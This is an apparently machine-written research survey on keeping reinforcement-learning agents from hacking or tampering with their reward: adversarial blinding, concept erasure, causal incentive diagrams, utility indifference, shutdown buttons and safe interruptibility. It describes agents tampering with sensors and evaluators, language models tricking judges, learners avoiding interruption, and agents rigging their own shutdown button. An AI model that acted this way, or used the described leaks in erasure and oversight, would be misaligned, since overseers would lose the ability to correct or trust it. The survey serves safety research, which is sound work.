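# Hiding or Decoupling the Reward Mechanism from a Learning Agent

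## The reward process and the two proposals of 2016

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts and receives a number, its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more likely. The reward should reflect how well the agent does some task. But an agent can sometimes raise its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, and training then makes the interference more likely. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested several remedies. Two of them were to keep the agent from understanding how its reward is produced, and to build it so that it does not try to influence certain things, including the reward function.

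Training runs in steps. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, a single number, and it takes an action $a_t$, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far into probabilities for the next action. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define the terms this way; the agent's objective is to pick actions that make average or discounted reward as high as possible. Algorithms differ in how they get there. One common family, policy gradients, moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each run in the direction

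$$\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward that followed action $a_t$. Actions with a lot of reward after them gain probability at the expense of the rest. $G_t$ is only a number, and the update is the same whether a robot earned it by cleaning the floor or by some trick with the sensor.

In a working system, reward "must be computed somewhere", as Amodei and colleagues put it, in a sensor or a set of transistors, though textbooks usually treat it as something the environment provides. An agent with broad enough control over its environment could tamper with those parts. A board-game program, for example, could in principle alter the sensor that counts the score. Their running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can clean the office or, with less work, close its eyes.

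The reward process is everything that produces the reward value: the sensors, any human raters, the reward code and the memory location that stores the value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the process measured what the designers want. When the robot closes its eyes, it receives the full observed reward, but the intended reward is the one appropriate for a dirty office.

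### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means obtaining high observed reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agent can do this without touching the reward process. The cleaning robot might make messes to clean them up or, if its designers reward it by how much bleach it uses, pour the bleach down the drain. Leike and colleagues reproduce a measured case from Atari games. Researchers trained a reward model (a neural network that learns from human feedback how much reward to give), froze it, and trained a fresh agent against it. The agent's score according to the model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. The agent had found a way of playing that the model scored too highly, without altering anything in the reward process.

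Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent influences the reward process itself. Leike and colleagues list four places where it could do so: the feedback that trains a reward model, the observation the model receives, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the reward. The game Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player's moves run arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory set its own score. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat. A more accurate reward model would in principle end the Atari exploit, but it would not help once the agent can overwrite the model's output. Preventing tampering requires making the hardware, software and feedback harder to interfere with.

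The border between the two is blurry, and closing the eyes is a borderline case, since it leaves the reward code unchanged but deprives it of input. Everitt and colleagues count a change to the input as tampering when it makes the relation between the world and the sensor reading fall outside the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this is acceptable. By that test, closing the eyes is tampering if the designers assumed they would be open, as they surely did.

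Sandboxes, file permissions and encryption limit an agent's ability to tamper, but not its incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They did not expect isolation to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They preferred designs under which the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, because these do not depend on the agent staying weak.

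Their remark about capability is now dated. Denison and colleagues demonstrated reward tampering in language models in 2024, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recounts, though under conditions that the experimenters had constructed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also used a constructed setup, giving a language model write access to its own evaluator during training so that it could make the evaluator return high scores for wrong solutions. The paper acknowledges that production coding systems do not usually grant such access, and that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than the remedy it studies. For now, restricting permissions looks like the simple first defence, and the argument for working on incentives concerns agents that get past those restrictions.

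### Adversarial blinding and variable indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists ten approaches to reward hacking, which its authors call preliminary. Third on the list is adversarial blinding, which borrows a technique for making a neural network lose track of a chosen variable. (The one work they cite for it is a 2014 paper by Hana Ajakan and colleagues on domain-adversarial networks, which learn features that do not reveal which dataset an input came from.) Amodei and colleagues suggest turning the technique on an agent, so that a chosen part of its surroundings stays beyond its understanding or, more strictly, shares no mutual information with the agent at all. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the agent's internal representation $Z$ and some variable $V$ of the reward process it is

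$$I(Z;V)=\sum_{z,v} p(z,v)\,\log\frac{p(z,v)}{p(z)\,p(v)},$$

which is zero exactly when $Z$ and $V$ are independent. Failing that, they say, one could at least penalise it. An agent that cannot represent how its reward arises should find the reward difficult to hack. They describe the idea as "cross-validation for agents" and leave the phrase unexplained. Cross-validation tests a model on data that its training did not include, so that memorising the training examples is no help; presumably the workings of the reward play the part of the withheld data.

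Variable indifference, ninth on the list, does not restrict what the agent knows. Amodei and colleagues write that designers often want an agent to optimise some variables in its environment without trying to optimise others. For example, the agent might be meant to maximise reward without optimising the reward function itself or manipulating people. They describe this as routing a powerful optimiser's pressure around parts of its environment. They expect a real solution to be useful throughout safety work, and they connect it with avoiding side effects and with counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

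They warn that the designers must single out the variables they care about in the world, rather than "aliased or partially observed versions of them". A variable is aliased when different situations give the same reading, as when a lens cap and a dark room both give a black image. Partial observation can be just as harmful. Suppose the designers want the robot not to interfere with what the staff tell it about messes, so they make it indifferent to the contents of its message inbox. Complaints made in the corridor never reach the inbox, so the robot may still gain by hiding when anyone walks past.

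Each suggestion takes up at most a paragraph and has no accompanying experiment. The experiments Amodei and colleagues propose for reward hacking involve "delusion boxes", in which an agent can distort its own perception to appear successful. They cite no earlier work for variable indifference, although their bibliography includes Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference, an early attempt to design rewards so that an agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a given event.

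### Knowledge, incentive and corrupted feedback

Separating an agent from its reward mechanism can mean any of three things. The agent may not know how the mechanism works. It may know but have no incentive to influence it. Or the designers may set up training so that the agent's actions cannot corrupt the feedback it learns from, regardless of its knowledge or incentives. Achieving one of these generally doesn't achieve the others, although people often speak as if it does.

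Blinding relies on keeping the agent ignorant, and an example in the 2016 paper itself shows a limit of this approach. A genetic algorithm (a search by random variation and selection) was meant to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. It found this loophole without any understanding of how the circuit would be tested. Reinforcement learning also works partly by trial and error, so a robot that shuts its eyes by chance and is rewarded for it will shut them more often. Blinding might therefore stop hacks that an agent has to work out, but it offers much less protection against those it finds by chance.

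Even an agent with no incentive to tamper with its feedback can still spoil it. For example, a robot that learns from a supervisor's ratings might happen to park where it blocks her view of the worst corner. Her ratings go up, and the update reinforces parking there. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that standard algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform poorly where agents can tamper with the mechanism behind it. They ask how to design an agent that pursues a given objective when it can influence *all* of its feedback.

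### Causal influence diagrams

One can often use a causal influence diagram to determine whether an agent could gain by interfering with some variable. The diagram has a square node for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for its reward (or utility) and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows the value of that node when it decides.

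The diagram for the cleaning robot has five nodes. The square is the robot's action. Solid arrows run from it to two round nodes, one for the mess in the office and one for the camera shutter, which can be open or closed. Arrows run from both of these to a third round node, the camera image, because the image depends on both. Another arrow runs from the image to the diamond, which represents the reward, because the reward code counts the messes in the image. The robot's action can therefore affect the reward through the mess, as the designers intended, or through the shutter, by blocking the camera.

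Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a rule for reading such drawings. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$, or a control incentive for short, if influencing $X$ is a means to more reward. To make this exact, let $U$ be the agent's total reward, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward it would get if a decision $d$ had its effect on $X$ but changed nothing else except what follows from $X$. There is a control incentive over $X$ if, given what the agent observes,

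$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

for every optimal policy $\pi^*$. The rule covers diagrams with a single decision, which may also stand for the choice of a whole policy. Such a diagram admits a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward.

Half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to the reward, changing $X$ cannot change the reward. In both cases the two expectations are equal. For the other half, the authors show that whenever the path exists, one can choose the numbers behind the arrows so that the incentive is real. A particular system may have different numbers, and its reward code may ignore a variable that has an arrow into it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.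 Some control incentives are also desirable, such as the robot's incentive to act on the mess, which also lies on such a path.

In the robot's diagram, the designers can break the unwanted path in two places. If they bolt the shutter open, the arrow from action to shutter disappears. If they compute the reward from a ceiling camera that the robot cannot reach, the shutter no longer leads to the reward. Blinding removes the dotted arrows, which represent information, but leaves the solid path from action through shutter to reward intact. It may lower the robot's chance of finding that path.

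*Agent Incentives* considers a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Because posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict. Suppose the reward is instead based on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system then no longer gains by changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to choose posts the user likes. This works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click, before the posts changed their opinions. If its training data already reflect the effect of earlier posts, changing opinions can again affect the reward through the model's predictions. This is essentially the problem with aliased variables that the 2016 paper warned about.

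The method has other limits, most of which are stated in the original work. It requires knowing the causal structure beforehand, the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and the method handles causal relations that change over time poorly. The definition also leaves out side effects, so a robot with no control incentive over the shutter may still knock it closed with the mop handle.

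### Language models and their graders

A large language model encounters its reward process late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model's actions are the words it writes, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a person. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes most such measures as proxies, with user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code. Such proxies can misfire, sometimes strangely. The report describes several versions of ChatGPT that began talking about goblins and gremlins in 2026, which OpenAI linked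 to a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites models that were trained against a language-model judge and learned to trick the judge by impersonating it. The office robot of 2016 would have had to discover its reward process by acting, but a language model can know a good deal about how grading works before it receives its first reward, because pretraining text includes accounts of unit tests, human raters and reinforcement learning itself.

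## Adversarial blinding by training a network to discard a variable

The technique that Amodei and colleagues wanted to apply to agents came from work on classification. Suppose a company has film reviews labelled positive or negative, and wants a program that also judges book reviews, for which it has no labels. A network trained on the film reviews may rely on words like "soundtrack", which don't help with books. In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) therefore trained a network to recognise the sentiment of a review while keeping its internal representation uninformative about the kind of product under review. They based this approach on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error on the new kind of review by the error on the old kind plus, among other terms, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two kinds apart.

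### The encoder and its adversary

An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, the representation $Z$. A task head predicts the label from $Z$, and an adversary predicts the hidden variable $V$ from the same $Z$. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train these parts together on one objective, which in simplified notation is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

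Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the encoder, the task head and the adversary, and each $L$ is a loss, which grows with the errors in a prediction. Training adjusts the encoder and the task head to minimize $E$, and the adversary to maximize it. Because of the minus sign, the adversary gets better at predicting $V$, while the encoder learns to improve the task head's predictions and worsen the adversary's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the adversary's loss.

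At each step, the encoder's parameters move by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size. Standard training software would add the two gradients, and the encoder would then learn to make $V$ easier to read. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) fixes this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass the layer leaves $Z$ unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary learns in the usual way, and the encoder moves in the direction that hurts it.

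In the office robot, the encoder would process the camera images, the task head would be the policy, with a reinforcement learning loss, and $V$ might be whether the supervisor is watching. The designers need training examples for which they know $V$, and $V$ has to vary among them. This makes the method hard to apply to the 2016 proposal, which was to keep the agent from understanding *how* its reward comes about. An adversary can learn to predict whether the camera shutter is open because its position varies. But the rule that converts an image into a reward usually stays the same throughout training, and a constant has zero mutual information with everything, so the penalty would be zero even for an agent whose weights encode the rule perfectly. To hide knowledge of the rule with this method, designers would have to train the agent under several reward rules and hide which one applies.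 With a language model, they might instead filter that knowledge out of the training text.

### What a fresh attacker recovers

An adversary that does no better than chance doesn't prove that $V$ is gone. If we measure its average log loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ in bits, the loss can't fall below $H(V\mid Z)$, the uncertainty about $V$ that remains given $Z$. Therefore

$$I(Z;V)=H(V)-H(V\mid Z)\;\geq\;H(V)-L_{\text{adv}}.$$

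The adversary's performance gives a lower bound on the information in $Z$, and a better predictor may find more.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much better a new classifier could recover a hidden variable than the adversary used in training. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji or whether the tweet had originally mentioned another user. The hidden variable was the writer's race (which their corpus infers from location and wording), gender or age. They balanced the data so that blind guessing would be right half the time. After training with a gradient reversal layer, they trained the new classifier, the attacker, on the encoder's representations of the same tweets, using the same architecture as the adversary. When the task was sentiment and the hidden variable was race,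 the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker's reached 56.0%.

| Task | Hidden variable | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed a fair amount of information about race but hardly any about gender or age. The attacker was even more accurate on tweets the encoder had not seen, recovering race 59.7% of the time when the main task was sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Some settings helped on one pair of task and attribute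 but made no difference or made things worse on another, and none stopped the leakage completely. They warn that the adversary's own score during training "cannot be trusted".

Leftover traces matter less for the original purpose, because a company that wants to classify book reviews can check whether accuracy on book reviews went up. An agent, though, could combine weak traces over time. Suppose $V$ stays the same for a whole day and the agent gets 101 independent readings of it, each right 56% of the time. A majority vote over those readings would be right about 89% of the time. Real readings would not be fully independent, so this overstates the effect. Still, accuracy only a few points above chance on single inputs is weak evidence that an agent with a memory is blind to $V$.

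### Erasing by formula

Later methods got firmer guarantees by restricting the class of attackers. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), RLACE, a method from 2022, uses the same adversarial game with linear functions on both sides. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. The paper proves that a linear predictor can't use $Z$ to predict $V$ any better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average of $Z$ is the same for every value of $V$. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a group of examples with the same $V$ is its output at the group's average $Z$. The predictor therefore gives every group the same output on average, and with a convex loss, variation around that output can't reduce the expected loss.

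LEACE brings the averages together with the smallest possible mean squared change:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data to equal variance in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that vary together with $V$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a variable with two values, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, and leaves the rest of the representation almost intact. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, logistic regression could then predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

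The guarantee does not cover non-linear attackers. Suppose one coordinate of $Z$ is 0 whenever the supervisor is away, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability whenever she is watching. The coordinate averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, yet its absolute value always reveals $V$. The theorem also covers convex losses and not accuracy, so even a linear threshold can help predict $V$. If she watches half the time, the rule "she is watching if the coordinate exceeds 0.5" is right 75% of the time.

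Such leaks are common in practice. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure in 13 language models on three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. After LEACE, a small, newly trained neural network still recovered the concept with an accuracy about 18 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Its accuracy was at chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Their method trains a non-linear classifier to detect the concept, then shifts each representation so that the classifier fails, while keeping it close to representations that the model produces naturally. Every few rounds, the method trains a new classifier, because an edit can leave behind information that the previous classifier missed.

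When damage to a second, wanted concept was limited to 3 points, the best version left an average leak of zero and brought the test classifier to chance in 32 of the 37 combinations that stayed within the limit. Avitan and colleagues call this a measurement under a fixed procedure, not a guarantee. The zero probably also understates the leak slightly, because for each combination they report the stage of editing at which the test classifier came closest to chance.

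Other classifiers sometimes recover more of the erased concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erased representations against three further kinds of classifier. On two datasets they stay within about 3 points of the baseline. On the third, the mention task on the collection of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used for race, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 57.3% against a baseline of 50.1%. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which discards whole dimensions of the representation, the concept gets steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain. Non-linear erasure works much better than it did in 2018, but the evidence covers only the classifiers that researchers have tried.

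All these figures describe edits to representations that a network has already learned. A reinforcement learning agent keeps changing, and *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient descent would evade an eraser during training by storing the concept non-linearly. One of its results is mildly worrying. Erasure cut the gap between a classifier's rates of recognising men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158. The paper also conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear attacker without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold $V$ in encrypted form. Encryption seems far-fetched for a cleaning robot, but a milder version of the problem seems plausible, because whenever information about $V$ earns reward,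 the reward gradient pushes the encoder to restore it in whatever form the adversary fails to detect.

### What independence costs

Suppose blinding worked perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the representation and the concept, and asks how much other information can survive. That depends on how closely the hidden variable is tied to what the task requires. Let $V$ be whether the staff are in, including the supervisor who rates the robot, and let $T$ be whether the meeting room needs cleaning. Each is as likely to be true as false, and because people make messes, $T$ equals $V$ with probability 0.9. The robot needs $T$, and the designers want to hide $V$. If $Z$ is independent of $V$, then

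$$I(Z;T)\leq I(Z;V)+I(Z;T\mid V)=I(Z;T\mid V)\leq H(T\mid V)\approx 0.469\text{ bits}.$$

More than half of the one bit in $T$ is lost, and even this bound overstates what an encoder can keep. The best possible encoder keeps 0.2 bits. It reveals $T$ in every case where $T$ and $V$ differ (10% of all cases) and in one ninth of the cases where they agree (another 10%). In the remaining 80%, it gives the same blank signal. Each signal is therefore equally common whether or not the staff are in. A robot with this encoder judges the room correctly 60% of the time, because it knows the answer in 20% of cases and guesses in the rest. A robot that knew only the forbidden variable would be right 90% of the time.

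The robot can also lose its blindness by learning $T$. Suppose it receives a blank signal, then opens the door and sees that the room is dirty. A blank signal occurs only when $T$ and $V$ agree, so the robot now knows that the staff are in. Learning $T$ reveals $V$ with certainty in 80% of cases. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts erasure over the whole dataset with erasure within each class of the task, and this encoder achieves only the first.

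Correlation with the task also made blinding less effective in the tweet experiments. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate in the training data, the attacker recovered race 60.6% of the time after adversarial training, against 56.0% with balanced data. Designers can lower $\lambda$ to get a more capable agent if they accept some leakage. If $V$ has nothing to do with the task, blinding need not reduce performance in principle. But parts of a reward process often matter to the task. For example, the robot's reward depends on the same camera image it needs to find the messes.

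### Planned hacks and stumbled-on hacks

None of the works on erasure discussed here reports blinding an agent to its reward process. They describe attempts to remove information such as gender, dialect and parts of speech from networks that classify or predict text. Whether blinding would reduce reward hacking is therefore still an open question.

The main objection remains that training reinforces hacks an agent finds by chance, and a small calculation shows how quickly. Take the extreme case of a robot that perceives nothing at all. In each run it either cleans, which scores 1, or covers its camera, which scores 2. It covers the camera with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter. Under the policy-gradient rule, a run in which it covers the camera changes $\theta$ in proportion to $2(1-p)$, and a run in which it cleans changes $\theta$ in proportion to $-p$.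 The average change is proportional to

$$p\cdot 2(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot p=p(1-p),$$

which is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1. If the robot starts with a 1% chance of covering its camera and the step size is 0.1, the average update takes it to 50% in about 1,100 runs. At no point does it represent the camera or the reward.

The best reply is that this works only for hacks the agent stumbles on. If the robot starts with a 0.1% chance, the same climb takes about 10,000 runs, and the time grows roughly in inverse proportion to the starting chance. Many attacks on a reward process would also need several correct steps in a row, such as finding the file that stores the reward, getting permission to write to it and entering a valid value. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each requiring one particular action out of ten, and only the full sequence earns extra reward. Random exploration completes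 it once in 100,000 attempts on average. An agent that planned the sequence might succeed the first time, but it can only make that plan if it can model the mechanism.

Blinding can also reduce the incentive for hacks that work only some of the time. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 2 for pushing a mess under the rug when its supervisor is away, 0 for doing so when she is watching, and 1 for honest cleaning in either case. If she watches half the time, a robot that can tell whether she is there learns to hide messes in her absence and clean in her presence, averaging 1.5. A robot whose representation is independent of her presence averages 1 whether it hides messes or cleans, so training doesn't favour the hack. If she watches only a quarter of the time, hiding messes averages 1.5 and the blinded robot learns to do it too. But it also does so in front of her, which makes the behaviour easier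 to catch.

This reply is weaker the more an agent explores. A training run with three million attempts would hit the one-in-100,000 sequence about 30 times by chance. If the early steps of an attack are themselves rewarded, training can also reinforce them one at a time, so the agent no longer has to find the full sequence by chance. When designers know where the relevant information is, withholding it is simpler than using an adversary to train the encoder to erase it. A coding agent without access to the test files, for example, can't plan around their contents, but training will still reinforce a shortcut that happens to pass the tests.

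## Rewards that make an agent indifferent to an event

One way to achieve variable indifference is to adjust the agent's reward. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who holds a detonator, ready to blow it up at any sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to operate, it would have no reason to do so.

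### Compensating the agent for what it loses

Armstrong's AI has a utility function $u$, which gives every possible world a number, and it acts to make the expected number as high as possible. He ties the explosives to a random event $X$: they go off if $X=1$ and stay quiet if $X=0$. Take all the worlds that share one history up to that moment. Let $E_1$ be those where $X=1$ and $E_0$ those where $X=0$, and let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the AI's expected utilities in the two groups. The new utility function $v$ equals $u$ everywhere except in $E_1$, where

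$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

If the AI expects a utility of 80 without an explosion and 5 with one, the designers add 75 to the utility of every world with an explosion. Worlds with and without an explosion now both average 80, so changing the odds of an explosion no longer changes the AI's expected utility. The designers can do this without understanding what $u$ values, as long as they can modify it. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for $X$. If the AI could work out the result beforehand, the formula would require averaging over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

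One could instead make the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. A LessWrong post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, argues against this because the AI would still prefer one outcome to the other. If it discovered that people had tampered with its beliefs, it might try to change them back.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put the idea to a harder test. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and have no incentive either to prevent the press or to cause it. Any agents it builds should obey the button too, and in every other respect it should do its normal task as well as it can. (Not everyone accepts the ban on causing a press.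 *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.)

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If it is too low, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button, and if it is too high, the agent will press the button itself or do some harm so that the programmers press it. Even a well-chosen constant goes out of date: an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has much more to lose. Soares and colleagues therefore use a variant of Armstrong's correction that depends on what the agent has done. The agent takes an action $a_1$, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its utility is $U_N$, the value of its normal work, if nobody presses, and $U_S+f(a_1)$ if someone does, where $U_S$ rewards a proper shutdown and

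$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1].$$

The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. The expected utility of $a_1$ is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent chooses its first action as if it were sure nobody would. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because $f$ does not depend on the second action and so cannot affect that choice.

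### Interruptions during training

These agents plan with known probabilities, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its behavior from experience, including being stopped. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) constructed an indifferent agent with no motive to manipulate the process by which people teach it values. The following year, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied an operator who repeatedly stops a learning agent. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers consider the outside work more important.

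Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy by another one, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step they move the entry towards a target:

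$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later reward. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, so forced actions lower its value estimates.

In a small example from the proof, with $\gamma=0.5$, one route earns 1 at every step, worth 2 in total, but passes through a state where the operator may force an action that earns 0. Another route avoids that state and earns 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first route is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid interruption by taking the second route, while Q-learning still prefers the first. Sarsa is easy to fix by having its update during an interruption use an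 action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the guarantee as algorithm-specific and asymptotic, meaning that it covers particular learning rules and holds only in the limit of long training. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the agent to keep visiting every state and trying every action, so interruptions can become near-certain only gradually. Orseau and Armstrong could not tell whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily have the property.

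### The wristband robot

Soares and colleagues found a flaw in their own correction. Suppose the agent's utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then "nobody presses" implies "heads", so $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$ is 10 and the agent builds the arm. It acts as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that somebody presses the button.

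The trick depends on the agent being able to change how likely the button press is. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, make this the central distinction of their paper. An event $X$ has an indicator $I_X$, which is 1 for complete histories in which $X$ happened, 0 for those in which it did not, and something in between when the history leaves the matter uncertain. Let $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ be its expected value after a partial history $h$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The event is unriggable if

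$$I_X^{\pi}(h)=I_X^{\pi'}(h)\quad\text{for all histories } h \text{ and all policies } \pi,\pi'.$$

Tomorrow's weather is unriggable for a robot, but whether its own button gets pressed usually isn't.

The running example is a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands at the door to people it judges to be 18 or over, and later it serves drinks. Half of the attendees are adults, and two thirds of people look like they belong to their actual age group. The robot can hand over a wristband, withhold it, or ask for ID. In one case in a hundred, a human checks the attendee's ID, corrects any mistake, and penalizes the robot for it.

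The robot has two rewards. The first is $R_a=-I_p-I_i$, where $I_p$ marks a penalty and $I_i$ marks a request for ID, which annoys the customer. The second is $R_d=I_d(2I_w-1)$, where $I_d$ marks a drink served and $I_w$ marks a wristband. Serving a drink gives $1$ if the customer has a wristband and $-1$ otherwise. Each reward works well on its own. To maximise $R_a$, the robot gives wristbands to those who look 18 and never asks for ID. To maximise $R_d$, it serves drinks to those who have wristbands.

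Added together, they produce a robot that gives everybody a wristband. If someone looks under age, the chance that they are both a minor and checked by a human is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{100}$, so the expected penalty for giving them a wristband is about 0.007. In all other cases the person keeps the wristband and buys a drink, which adds about 0.993 in expected reward. Withholding the wristband has an expected value of 0. Over all attendees, the robot averages 0.99 by handing out wristbands freely, and 149/300, or about 0.50, by handing them out honestly.

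### Making the drink depend on another event

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three goals a designer may have. The first is to make the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event, which is what the venue needs. The second, effective disbelief, is to have the agent behave as if an event could never happen. The third, seamless transition, is to change the agent's reward without the agent preparing for the change or resisting it.

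For the first goal they replace the riggable event with an unriggable one. The policy counterfactual does so by asking what would have happened if the robot had followed a fixed default policy $\pi_0$. At the venue, $\pi_0$ is to ask everyone for ID, and the new event $Y$ is "this person would have a wristband if the robot always asked". Its indicator is

$$I_Y(h)=\sum_s \mu(s_0=s\mid h)\;I_X(\pi_0,s,\mu).$$

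Here $\mu$ is the world model, which gives the probabilities of everything that can happen. The first factor is the probability, given what the robot has seen, that the evening started in state $s$, and the second is the probability that $\pi_0$ would lead from there to a wristband. The robot can learn more about the starting state but cannot change it, so $Y$ is unriggable.

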